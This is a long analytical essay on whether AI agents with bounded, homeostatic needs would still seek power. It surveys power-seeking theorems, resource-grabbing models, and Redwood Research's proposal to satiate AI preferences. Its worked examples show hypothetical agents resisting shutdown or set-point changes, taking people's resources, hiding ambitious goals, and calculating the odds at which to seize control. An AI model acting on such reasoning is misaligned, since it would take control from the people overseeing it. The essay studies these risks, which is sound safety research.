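Critics of the weak-constraint argument have asked what would keep the constraints intact in an agent that edits its own program. Unlike a cosmic ray, which changes a system at random, such an agent chooses its changes and can alter a thousand constraints at once. Loosemore answers that the agent would use its existing motives to judge any proposed change, and so would reject one that conflicted with them.

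Loosemore had been much less confident in 2005. He wrote then that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would permanently switch off his anger if he could. He attributed this wish to self-knowledge, not to some further motive. An AI could actually make such changes to itself, so he expected it to end up in a state "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". He imagined an AI built with only curiosity, which realizes that it could make itself enjoy anything, even making paperclips. He thought it would choose compassion, because most other choices risked the eventual destruction of all sentient life, but he described it as only slightly inclined that way.

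The curious AI has a single motive, while the AGI in the 2011 account has a great many, and a change would have to fit with most of them. That makes the later account more plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the earlier one. Loosemore thought his regret about shouting showed that self-knowledge can override a built-in motive. If it can override one, it could perhaps override several.

In the 2005 message, the compassionate AI would then shut down every rival AI in the world until it could redesign their motives, in case one of them turned out to be dangerous. So even in Loosemore's hopeful scenario, an agent with good and stable motives takes control of a whole technology because doing so is useful, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected.

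Other critics doubted that anyone could choose the right constraints. Loosemore considered a designed AGI safer than an upload, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, because designers could control the AGI's motives. Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, replied that designers would have to predict that a motive was safe and then implement it correctly, and that both tasks were difficult. He called the first an "inverse ethics problem". Designers start from an incomplete list of acceptable behaviours and must find a motive that produces all of them without causing misbehaviour in situations nobody has thought of. The second task requires organizations that want to do it properly despite competition, and programmers who don't make serious mistakes.

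Weak constraints help with the second task, since a single bug does less damage. They may make the first task harder, because there is no goal statement to inspect. Sandberg preferred uploads partly because human motives, though messy and unreliable, are fairly well known, and people have long experience of building societies out of unfriendly humans. But he thought that if AGI developed slowly, there would be time to find and correct bad motives, and he considered slow development much more likely than a sudden leap.

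Loosemore proposed to look for bad motives by experiment. Small artificial minds would face threats and meet one another in virtual worlds while researchers watched their thoughts for signs of breakdown. He saw no place for proof, and in the message that Wilson answered, he compared proving something about an AGI's behaviour to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson objected that an AGI open to formal verification would be more like ordinary software than like an organism, and that computers are better suited to running ordinary software.

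Loosemore cites people as evidence that swarm relaxation works. In 2014 he counted about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences in existence and no logical ones of human ability. But he acknowledged that humans aren't safe, and he wanted to leave out the selfish and aggressive parts of their motivation, which would produce a kind of mind that nobody has observed. Others had already argued in the 2005 discussion that a human-like AGI would lose any safety advantage unless it was perfectly human-like. People also can't rewrite their own motives at will, so they provide little evidence about agents that can.

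In the longer version of his paper, Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation AGI. The most capable AI systems are now large neural networks, which spread what they have learned over billions of numerical weights, much as he recommended. But they are an imperfect test of his theory because developers train them against explicit numerical scores.

### Drives in OpenCog and MicroPsi

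Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach have also designed AGIs around drives, though the stability of those drives depends less on a general theory of weak constraints. Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* describes OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, as a big, messy system with various human-like drives, unlike an AGI that maximizes utility under one supreme goal. But it also describes OpenCog as deliberately exploiting several mental processes that might combine in ways nobody anticipated. This is an objection to the case for stability, because the drives may have an extreme joint effect even if each one is moderate.

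In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute and Goertzel discussed the expected-utility picture and disagreed about how much instrumental convergence implies. Muehlhauser held that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something humans don't want, because human wishes are complicated and easy to get wrong. He said that an AGI whose final goal was to solve a mathematical problem would be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. Goertzel replied that this assumed a much stronger meaning of "convergent" than Bostrom's. He argued that even if certain means are useful for most goals, a particular AGI with particular drives wouldn't necessarily use them without limit.

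Bach leaves survival out of MicroPsi's list of needs, so the agent has no built-in reason to secure its existence for the next million years. Omohundro would answer that the agent still has to survive to keep meeting the needs it does have. How far ahead the agent plans would then matter more than whether survival is one of its needs.

### Several set points at once

Homeostatic goals might also restrain an agent that does calculate expected utility. Penalizing excess is stricter than mild optimization, which only requires that an agent not try too hard. A mild optimizer may accept a surplus it happens to get, but a homeostatic agent works to get rid of it.

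With several set points, the needs also compete for the agent's effort. Suppose the agent tries to keep a total loss as low as possible:

L = Σ (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the present level of each regulated variable and sᵢ its set point. Cutting a deviation from 10 to 9 lowers the loss from 100 to 81, which saves 19. Cutting one from 1 to 0 saves only 1. In general, taking one unit off a deviation of d saves 2d − 1, so the agent gains most by working on the need it has neglected most.

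Suppose the robot's charge is ten points too low and its motor four degrees too hot, and each unit of effort corrects one point or one degree. The loss is the sum of the squared deviations, so the first six units all go to the battery, where they reduce the loss by 19, 17, 15, 13, 11 and 9. Cooling the motor by one degree would reduce it by only 7. Both deviations are then 4, and the robot alternates between them until it reaches both set points. If the deviations were not squared, every unit of effort would reduce the loss by 1 whether it went to the battery or the motor, and the robot could leave its motor hot until the battery was at its set point.

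Squaring has a drawback when a set point is hard to reach. Suppose the battery is so worn that the robot struggles to keep it at 50 per cent, and the deviation is 30 points. One more point of charge would reduce the loss by 59, so the robot would run its motor seven degrees too hot to get it, which adds 49. If the deviation were only one point, the robot wouldn't overheat the motor by even two degrees to gain a point of charge. The loss can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit, so a badly chosen set point can make one need dominate all the others. Someone could manipulate the robot in the same way by draining its battery.

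When both readings are at their set points, the loss is zero and no action can lower it. A robot that minimizes only its present loss will then rest, but one that also counts expected future losses may still stock the shed in case the power fails.

Resting is supposed to make homeostatic agents easier to interrupt. An agent that maximizes output loses whatever it would have produced while switched off. If someone switches off our robot for an hour and its charge drops five points, the loss is 25, and the robot can recharge afterwards. It might accept this loss if resisting would overheat its motor by more than five degrees.

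Permanent shutdown is less straightforward, because the robot's incentives depend on how its designers score it once it is off. If they score its empty battery, the deviation is 80 points and the loss is 6,400 for every period it stays off, which is a strong reason to resist. If they stop counting at shutdown, its future loss is zero, the best possible result. The robot would then have no reason to resist, but it might have a reason to switch itself off, since any running robot will sometimes miss its set points. Changing a set point raises a similar problem. If the staff want to lower the target charge from 80 to 60 per cent and the robot evaluates the plan by its existing target, it expects a loss of 400 per period. An agent with bounded needs often has less to lose from a correction than a quantity maximizer does, but it can still have something to lose.

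### Money and protection against risk

Some useful things don't become harmful in larger amounts. An agent can always use more money or better protection against future risks, and it can gather them in advance, whereas it can't store up the correct motor temperature for next week. The case for homeostatic agents relies on diminishing returns to keep such aims under control. Economists generally assume that each additional unit of money is worth less to a person than the one before. Diminishing returns also explain why people tend to prefer a moderate amount of many goods to an extreme amount of one.

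A logarithm is a common way to represent diminishing returns. Suppose having m units of money adds ln m to the robot's utility, and a deviation of d points in its battery charge subtracts d². Going from one unit of money to a billion adds about 21. Letting the charge slip five points for the same period subtracts 25, so the robot would refuse to let it slip that far even for a billion. A deviation of 30 points subtracts 900, and no fortune that could physically exist would make up for it. With logarithmic returns, then, even an open-ended interest in power grids would not lead the robot to sacrifice its battery charge.

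Diminishing returns alone don't make the robot stop, however. If it has 1,000 units of money, the next one adds about 0.001 to its utility. With a billion units, the next one still adds about a billionth. The set points do little to prevent this, because the squared loss is almost flat near them. Warming the motor 0.03 degrees above its set point adds only 0.0009 to the loss, so a robot with 1,000 units would accept that much discomfort to gain one more. For the robot to stop, some other drawback has to outweigh the gain, such as a fixed amount of effort for every action or a set point for the amount of money it holds.

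Safety goals need a limit as well. An AI that cared intensely about never causing harm might use all the resources it could get to check that it hadn't caused any, unless it valued each further check less than the last and had other goals that eventually mattered more to it.

Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, an agent with several needs usually has something better to do than keep pursuing a single goal, because its battery keeps running down and its motor keeps heating up. This restrains an agent that has to choose how to spend its time, but an agent that could build a helper to earn money for it would not have to choose.

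## The case that the outcome depends on power, options and surroundings

On a third view, an agent's design may matter less than either side supposes, because the same set points can produce a restful agent in one setting and an acquisitive one in another. A warehouse robot that can only drive to its dock and back has nothing left to do once its battery is full. If it could buy power stations and nobody could stop it, its needs might be just as modest, but buying one might have almost no drawbacks.

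Few people have argued for this view about homeostatic agents in particular. Most of its support comes from formal work on AI agents in general, by people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. They name four factors that affect the outcome: how many more outcomes the agent can reach by staying switched on and gaining power, how much it would gain from resources beyond those it already has, whether anyone can resist it or offer it a better bargain, and how good its prospects are if it leaves things as they are.

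### Counting outcomes

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simple environments, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. Their proof covered only agents that always choose the best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to satisficers and many other kinds of agent.

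Suppose, for example, that our robot must end up either switched off or running in one of three warehouses. It gives these four outcomes the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, then picks at random between the two that score at least 5. There are 24 ways to assign the scores. In 12 of them, being off scores 10 or 6, so the robot switches off half the time. In the other 12, both acceptable outcomes are warehouses, so it always stays on. Averaged over all 24 assignments, the robot stays on three-quarters of the time.

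Changing the threshold doesn't change this average, which stays at one in four. If the robot accepts anything that scores at least 2, being off is acceptable in 18 of the 24 assignments, and the robot chooses it a third of the time in those 18. If it accepts only scores of at least 8, it is in effect a maximizer, and it switches off in six of the 24. So if we know nothing about an agent's goals, one that settles for less is no more likely to accept shutdown than a maximizer.

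Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is certain to survive under two of them and as likely to die as to eat a fruit under the other four, so it is never certain to die. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency toward survival holds for agents that pick the worst outcome and for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. It also holds for any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that scores each outcome by its squared distance from a set point.

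These decision rules are all "retargetable", Turner and Tadepalli's term for rules under which changing a setting, for instance by swapping the scores of two outcomes, can move the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For every assignment of scores that makes a maximizing robot switch off, three different swaps would each send it to a different warehouse. If staying on led to 500 times as many outcomes as shutdown, at least 500 times as many assignments would favour staying on as switching off.

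The count includes only outcomes that the agent can bring about, so it depends on the agent's power. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of traps and treasure spread over many rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing video games, never learns to leave the first room, so no change in its rewards will send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game and responds to such changes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce stronger tendencies to seek power. An agent that acts at random would show no such tendency, because it isn't pursuing any goal, even a randomly chosen one.

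The figure of three in four is an average over goals. It doesn't give the probability that a particular robot will stay on, because nobody who builds a robot chooses its goals by shuffling scores. Shuffling also tends to destroy a set point. Suppose the possible outcomes are being off with an empty battery and running with a charge of 60, 80 or 100 per cent. A robot with a set point of 80 and a squared penalty scores them −6,400, −400, 0 and −400. If we swap the scores for being off and for 80 per cent, the resulting agent ranks an empty battery best, 60 and 100 equal second, and 80 worst. No set point for charge would produce that ranking. Many of the goals in the average are therefore not homeostatic. The original robot prefers to stay on because its designers gave an empty battery a very bad score, not because of the number of other outcomes.

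The theorem is more informative about an AI whose goals come from a training process that its developers don't fully understand. Even then, Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. They list cases in which the results are not worrying or don't apply, such as when an AI shares human interests or when its decisions are not retargetable.

### When an agent leaves a region alone

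*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents another model, based on resources instead of numbers of outcomes. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, and its actions in each region can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

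Suppose people live in a region the agent doesn't care about. If taking the region's resources yields at least as much as it uses up, the agent loses nothing by taking them, and at least one of its best plans includes doing so. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans involve taking some of them. An agent that cares about the region to a limited degree will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

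Bounded needs affect the second of these results, which applies only when the agent has room for improvement. An agent that can already meet its needs perfectly with its own resources has none. Its needs then give it no reason to prefer taking the people's resources over leaving them alone, or the reverse, so even a small consideration, such as the fuel needed to reach the region, could decide what it does.

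Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their model with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, it burns every bit, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about.

The result is different when the agent has a set point. Say it has a home region of ten 0s beside an inhabited region of ten bits, and it wants exactly five 1s at home. It can burn five of its own bits and use the energy to flip the other five, so it doesn't need its neighbours' bits. But if it wants eight 1s, it has only two bits of its own to spare and must burn six of its neighbours'. Both needs are bounded, but the agent can meet only the first with its own bits. The model also assumes that the agent knows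 exactly what each action will do. An agent that feared some of its bits might flip back could want a reserve, and might have to take it from its neighbours.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how strong its neighbours are. In the model, an agent trades with others only while trade brings it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole might well cooperate, but one that could overpower everyone would take what it wanted unless its goals gave it a reason not to. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they don't think plentiful resources in space would protect the Earth, since an agent could also use the sunlight that falls here, about ten million joules a day on each square metre of land. This argument applies to an agent that can always use more energy, but not to one that already has enough.

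### From keeping options open to taking over

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people have concluded far too much from these theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues, much as Goertzel did, that power can be useful for many goals without every agent pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. We can infer little about an agent with many goals from a theorem about what is useful for one goal at a time.

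Thorstad finds the model of regions unsurprising. An agent with no concern for people will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without a thought for their welfare. But designers could give the inhabited region a high weight, and then the agent would want to move resources into it. Thorstad calls choosing a high weight "a simple matter" for designers. That is true in the model, where someone types in the weights, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anybody can reliably do the equivalent for a trained AI. Designers could also bound the agent's utility, so that gains elsewhere would eventually stop outweighing harm to people. A set point is one way to do this, but the example of the eight bits shows that it isn't always enough. An agent that doesn't care about its neighbours can harm them to satisfy a bounded need, if that need is large.

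Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the counting argument with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

We can do the same to our robot by supposing there are nine lockers in which it could be switched off. Nine of its twelve possible outcomes are now shutdowns, and on average it stays on only one time in four. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, a few more lockers would remove much of the danger. A sensible robot would arguably regard all nine lockers as the same, but then it might regard the three warehouses as the same too, and counting them would not help us predict its behaviour. This is a serious problem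 for applying the argument to homeostatic agents, because a robot that cares only about its charge and motor temperature has no preference between two warehouses where both readings are at their set points.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, he would commit a crime under most arrangements of the numbers. Yet a longer list of crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, and he doesn't think he avoids them by luck. He expects that an intelligent AI with reasonably good training would not acquire terrible values by luck.

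How convincing this is depends on how well training works, and his evidence on that point is thin. He asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can recognize a bad plan, but is much weaker evidence about what a more powerful agent would do when it had something to gain.

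Thorstad draws support from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who studied what follows from very few assumptions about an AI's desires. In Thorstad's summary, Gallow found only three general tendencies: to keep options open, to keep one's current aims, and to leave less of the future to chance. The last resembles assurance maximization, but it is only a tendency and doesn't imply that the agent would pursue certainty whatever it had to give up. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

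### Agents that are easy to please

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of what Gallow and Thorstad reject. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. Suppose one position lets an agent do everything that another would, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely than not to choose the first position. This holds for any number of lockers. If a robot that stays on today can still enter any locker tomorrow, staying on gives it every option that shutdown would, and others too.

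Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that for such choices no measure of power can predict in every case what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one outcome and get the other three with equal probability. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth, expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, so it chooses B.

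A homeostatic agent can be easy or hard to satisfy. A robot that accepts any charge between 60 and 90 per cent is easy to satisfy, and mainly needs protection from the few outcomes in which its battery runs flat. If it must hold its charge at 80 per cent to six decimal places, it is hard to satisfy and needs fine control over its surroundings. The width of the acceptable range may therefore matter as much as whether the agent has one.

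Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer any other position to absolute power. Near-absolute power would tempt most such agents too, unless seeking it had serious drawbacks or their prospects without it were already very good. In a world of many rivals, like the human world today, seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, so Tarsney thinks the theory may predict little there.

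The exception for good prospects matters most for a satisfied agent. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to our robot and a failed attempt to seize it is worth 0. If the robot's present prospects are worth 0.5, it will make the attempt once it puts its chance of success above 50 per cent. If they are worth 0.98, it will wait until the chance is above 98 per cent. A satisfied robot therefore needs much better odds before it tries to seize control, but a powerful enough robot could still have them. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and allows that those goals may make the systems averse to seeking power.

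### Paying for good behaviour

One practical proposal is to deliberately keep an AI's prospects good. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that training will probably give AI systems some wants that their developers didn't intend. Some of these may be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, which developers can grant using almost no resources. The paper proposes that developers satisfy such wants as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control and satisfying the wants doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

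The main analogy is with hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, and a well-fed person can be decent, but almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. Redwood Research also compares an AI to a dog in training. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who is watching and controls the food. If the dog is out of sight, or has found a spilled bag of biscuits, its hunger makes it less obedient. The AI systems Redwood Research has in mind would do safety research that people can't easily check, so they would often be in the position of the unwatched dog.

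Developers would first have to find out how much payment is enough. They would offer the AI a choice between two deals. One is a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well. The other is a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise, such as no payment. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the deals. They repeat the test on various tasks, then make the payment throughout the AI's normal work unless they catch it misbehaving.

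Suppose the thing the AI wants most is worth 100 to it and the neutral outcome is worth 0. The guaranteed outcome must then be worth 99. If the AI tried to seize control, it would gain only 1 by succeeding and lose 99 by failing, so it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. An AI guaranteed only 20 would need to be just over 20 per cent sure. Redwood Research also hopes that an AI which no longer has to worry about its score would give more attention to its better motives, such as a wish to be helpful.

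This calculation includes only the wants that developers know about and can grant, but an AI might also hide an ambitious goal. Redwood Research considers an AI whose motives are nine-tenths easily satisfied and one-tenth ambitious. Once developers satisfy the first part, the ambitious part drives most of what the AI does, although the AI would still be reluctant to lose what developers give it. Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they look. Developers can easily give an AI a high score, but if the AI wants the score because it would bring lasting power, that want is hard to satisfy.

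The AI also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the developers will keep it, the deal is worth 59.4 to it, and it will rebel if it is more than about 59 per cent sure of success. Developers control so much of what an AI sees that it may reasonably suspect a trick. Under the proposal, developers would therefore keep their word even in experiments.

An agent confident of success is the hardest case. Its confidence may be mistaken, and Redwood Research notes that current AI systems often take on more than they can manage, but a vastly superhuman AI might be right. Redwood Research doubts that such an AI would stay content under human control unless it largely shared human aims. It therefore recommends satisfying preferences that take few resources mainly for earlier systems that can't yet take over.

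A small trial with Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 Opus showed how difficult the first step is. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two conversations it chose a guaranteed donation to charity, and in the other it declined both deals. An AI might answer this way whether it had no hidden wants or was concealing them.

Satisfaction may also reduce an AI's effort. A system that no longer cares much about its score might give up on a program that has failed its tests ten times. Developers could train it to keep trying, but Redwood Research warns that this training might leave it dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to provide, much as people get used to a comfortable life and come to want more.

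## How large a reserve an uncertain agent would want

Eating too much is harmful, but storing extra food may not be. Our warehouse robot's set point for charge also doesn't limit how many spare batteries it keeps in its shed. How many it would want depends on the risks it faces and what each battery costs to keep.

A limit on how much an animal eats is a poor guide to how much it will store. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) reviews experiments in which hamsters went without food. Afterwards the hamsters ate little more than usual but hoarded far more, whereas rats and mice typically eat more after a fast. Siberian hamsters given the hunger hormone ghrelin, at levels similar to those after a 48-hour fast, ate slightly more at first and then hoarded heavily for a long time. Eating and hoarding also depend on partly different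 brain regions. Damage to one part of the hypothalamus reduced the extra eating that a hunger-promoting chemical causes, but not the extra hoarding.

Body fat is an intermediate case. It is a store that protects the body's energy supply when food runs short, but its weight makes a surplus harmful to the animal carrying it. The body also regulates the amount of fat around a set point.

### A margin inside the battery

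An agent can protect itself without any external store by aiming slightly above its set point. Suppose the robot can't control its charge exactly, so the final reading scatters around the level it aims for in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its loss is the squared distance from 80 per cent, the expected loss is

(aim − 80)² + 4

where the 4 is the variance of the scatter. Aiming higher or lower does nothing to reduce the 4, so the robot aims at exactly 80, and it would do the same if the scatter were ten times as wide.

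The robot keeps a margin above its set point when a deficit is worse than a surplus. Suppose the penalty is 9 for each point below 80 and 1 for each point above. Aiming slightly higher adds 1 per point to the penalty if the charge ends up too high and removes 9 per point if it ends up too low. These effects balance when a surplus is nine times as likely as a deficit, so the robot aims high enough to avoid a deficit 90 per cent of the time. On a bell curve, that means aiming 1.28 standard deviations above the set point, at about 82.6 per cent. If a deficit is 999 times as bad as a surplus, the robot aims 3.09 standard deviations above, at about 86.2 per cent, and avoids a deficit 99.9 per cent of the time. Making deficits a thousand times worse again would raise the aim by only another 3.3 points.

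The margin is proportional to the scatter, so a robot with better control over its charge needs a smaller margin. But the robot also has a reason to improve its control, which is a small case of assurance maximization. Under the squared loss, halving the standard deviation from 2 points to 1 reduces the expected loss by 3, halving it again reduces the loss by 0.75, and the next halving reduces it by about 0.19. Each halving reduces the loss by a quarter as much as the one before, so the robot stops when the next reduction is too small to justify the resources it would take.

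### A store outside the battery

In the shed, the limit has to come from the drawbacks of holding each unit. Each one takes up space and needs upkeep, and the robot can't use it for anything else while keeping it in reserve.

Suppose the robot needs one unit of fuel a week, and a week without fuel carries a penalty of 1,000. Each weekly delivery has a 0.1 chance of failing, independently of the others. The robot needs its first stored unit if one delivery fails, its second if two fail in a row, and its nth with probability 0.1ⁿ. The first unit is therefore worth 100, the second 10, the third 1 and the fourth 0.1. If holding a unit carries a penalty of 1, the robot stops at about three units. Reducing that penalty to one millionth raises the reserve by only six units, to about nine.

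The outcome is very different if long disruptions are only a little rarer than short ones. Suppose the chance of needing at least n units is 1/n. The thousandth unit is then worth 1, so the robot stops at 1,000 units if the holding cost is 1, and at a billion if it is one millionth. If the holding cost is zero, the robot never stops under either pattern, because one more unit always helps a little.

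These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real system, but they show that how quickly risks become rarer as they get larger can matter more than the price of storage. That rate depends partly on what the agent knows. A robot that did not know how often deliveries fail might treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It would then put the chance of n failures in a row at 1/(n + 1), almost the same as in the second example. But if nine deliveries arrived without a failure, its estimate of the chance of four failures in a row would fall from one in five to one in 1,001.

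| What the robot believes about deliveries | Units stored at a holding cost of 1 | Units stored at one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails with probability 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Failure rate unknown, no experience | 999 | about 1 billion |
| Failure rate unknown, nine successes so far | 3 | 30 |
| One per cent chance that they have stopped for good; value of later needs falls by a tenth a week | 21 | 152 |

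After nine good weeks, the desired store falls from 999 units to three. An agent that learns well may therefore want a much smaller reserve than an equally cautious but ignorant one, at least against risks it can observe often.

The last row describes a single event that stops every delivery at once, such as the supplier going bankrupt. Every additional unit then has a one per cent chance of being useful, however many the robot already has. A robot that cared equally about every future week would value each additional unit at 10 and keep adding to its store. Discounting makes the store finite here because the robot wouldn't need the hundredth unit for a hundred weeks.

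### Repeated checks and defences

The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's agent, which keeps recounting its paperclips because it can never be certain. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the batch contains a mistake, that a mistake lowers the agent's utility by 1,000, and that each recount catches an existing mistake nine times out of ten. The first recount is worth 90, the second 9 and the third 0.9. The agent stops after two recounts if each one lowers its utility by 1, and after eight if each lowers it by one millionth.

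The recounts may also share a flaw. If the agent's camera can't detect a certain kind of defect, every recount through that camera will miss it. A common cause of failure makes extra checks of the same kind less valuable, even though it makes extra fuel more valuable. The agent could build a different kind of camera, and then another, but each would help only if it caught errors that all the earlier ones missed. Uncertainty alone therefore justifies only a modest amount of checking, unless checks use almost no resources and the agent has nothing else to do, which is the condition Bostrom attached to the example.

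Defence is harder to limit. An agent may never have seen an attack, so it has no record like the nine good deliveries to learn from, and it may not know of any ceiling on a rival's strength. Suppose the chance that a rival could break through n units of defence is 1/n, and that a breakthrough would cause a loss of 1,000. The nth unit is useful only if the rival is strong enough to defeat n − 1 units but not n, so it is worth about 1,000/n². The agent builds 32 units if each costs 1, and 31,623 if each costs a millionth. The larger figure is still far below a billion, because the loss is 1,000 however strong the attack is. But unlike the number of recounts, the number of units rises steeply as building gets cheaper.

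A rival may also build up its own forces to match the agent's, in which case the agent's estimate of what it needs will keep rising. Defences can make neighbours hostile too. If each unit adds enough hostility to cause an expected loss of one thousandth, the agent stops at 1,000 units even if building them uses no resources. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an agent would defend its success forever is stronger than their argument that it would never be certain, but its strength depends on how the agent's neighbours react and how much the agent cares about the distant future.

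### Saving for bad years

Economists have studied a similar problem called precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, Kimball (1989) distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much someone dislikes uncertainty, from prudence, which is the tendency to prepare for it. In his model, a person chooses how much to consume now and how much to leave for a second period in which income is uncertain. If v is the utility of second-period consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. The person saves more under risk if the third derivative, v‴, is positive, meaning that a bad year raises the value of an extra unit more than an equally good year lowers it.

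A small risk affects saving about as much as a certain loss equal to half the risk's variance times the person's prudence. With logarithmic utility, prudence is 2/x, where x is the amount the person expects to have, so greater wealth weakens the motive to save against a given risk without removing it. Someone who expects 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, saves as though 1 unit were already lost. Someone who expects 1,000 units and faces the same risk saves as though a tenth of a unit were lost.

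Quadratic utility has a third derivative of zero, so, as Kimball notes, adding a risk with an average of zero leaves saving unchanged. This is why the robot with a squared loss aimed at exactly 80 per cent. The result assumes that the agent consumes everything it has saved, so it doesn't show that a squared penalty would prevent hoarding by an agent with a shed, which can leave some of its savings unused.

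Suppose the robot needs 10 units next winter, its loss is the square of any shortfall, and it can leave any surplus in the shed. It has stored 8 units and expects a delivery of 2. If the delivery is certain, a ninth stored unit is worth nothing. If the delivery is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the robot will be 2 units short half the time, for an expected loss of 2. Storing a ninth unit cuts the expected loss to 0.5, storing a tenth cuts it to zero, and an eleventh would add nothing. Being able to store a surplus gives the robot a reason for precaution that squared loss alone did not. That reason ends once the robot has covered the worst case, and would continue indefinitely only if there were no worst case.

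The economist Christopher Carroll's buffer-stock model adds impatience. The people in it would spend more than they earn if their income were certain, but they worry about losing it. Worry leads them to save when their savings are low compared with their income, and impatience leads them to spend when their savings are high, so they return to a target in between. This target behaves like a set point for the reserve, though it comes from the balance between the two motives and moves when the risk changes. The robot would have a similar target if holding fuel took resources it would rather use for something else.

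For more patient savers, wealth can grow forever. *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) models a consumer who lives forever, discounts the future and earns interest on savings. If the long-run interest rate is higher than the consumer's discount rate, consumption eventually grows without bound. If the two rates are equal, consumption still grows without bound when income is uncertain enough, but it generally settles at a finite level when income is known in advance.

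The proof follows the value of one extra unit of wealth. A consumer who expected that value to rise would save more now, so under the best plan it never rises on average, and in the long run it must settle. If it settled above zero, consumption would settle too. But steady consumption out of an unpredictable income eventually makes savings drift away from any fixed level. Savings can't fall forever, because borrowing has a limit, and if they rise forever, the value of an extra unit falls to zero. So the value must settle at zero. Chamberlain and Wilson think it is "a bit misleading" to attribute this result to risk aversion. In one of their examples, a consumer with quadratic utility and a finite lifespan spends exactly what it earns each period, and its consumption has no tendency to rise, however risky its income is.

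The theorem assumes that utility rises with every increase in consumption. Utility has a ceiling, but the consumer never reaches it. If utility is 1 − 1/(1 + c), for example, where c is consumption, it never exceeds 1, yet a billion units are still better than a million. The value of an extra unit approaches zero only as consumption grows without limit. For an agent with a set point, that value reaches zero at the set point, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. The same reasoning would suggest that such an agent meets its need more and more reliably but never consumes more than it needs.

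A finite store may be enough for that. If the robot needs 10 units a year and its stored resources safely grow by 5 per cent a year, a store of 200 produces 10 units every year even if all deliveries stop. Anything above 200 is useless to it. If the growth could fail, no finite store would be perfectly safe, and the earlier calculations would apply again.

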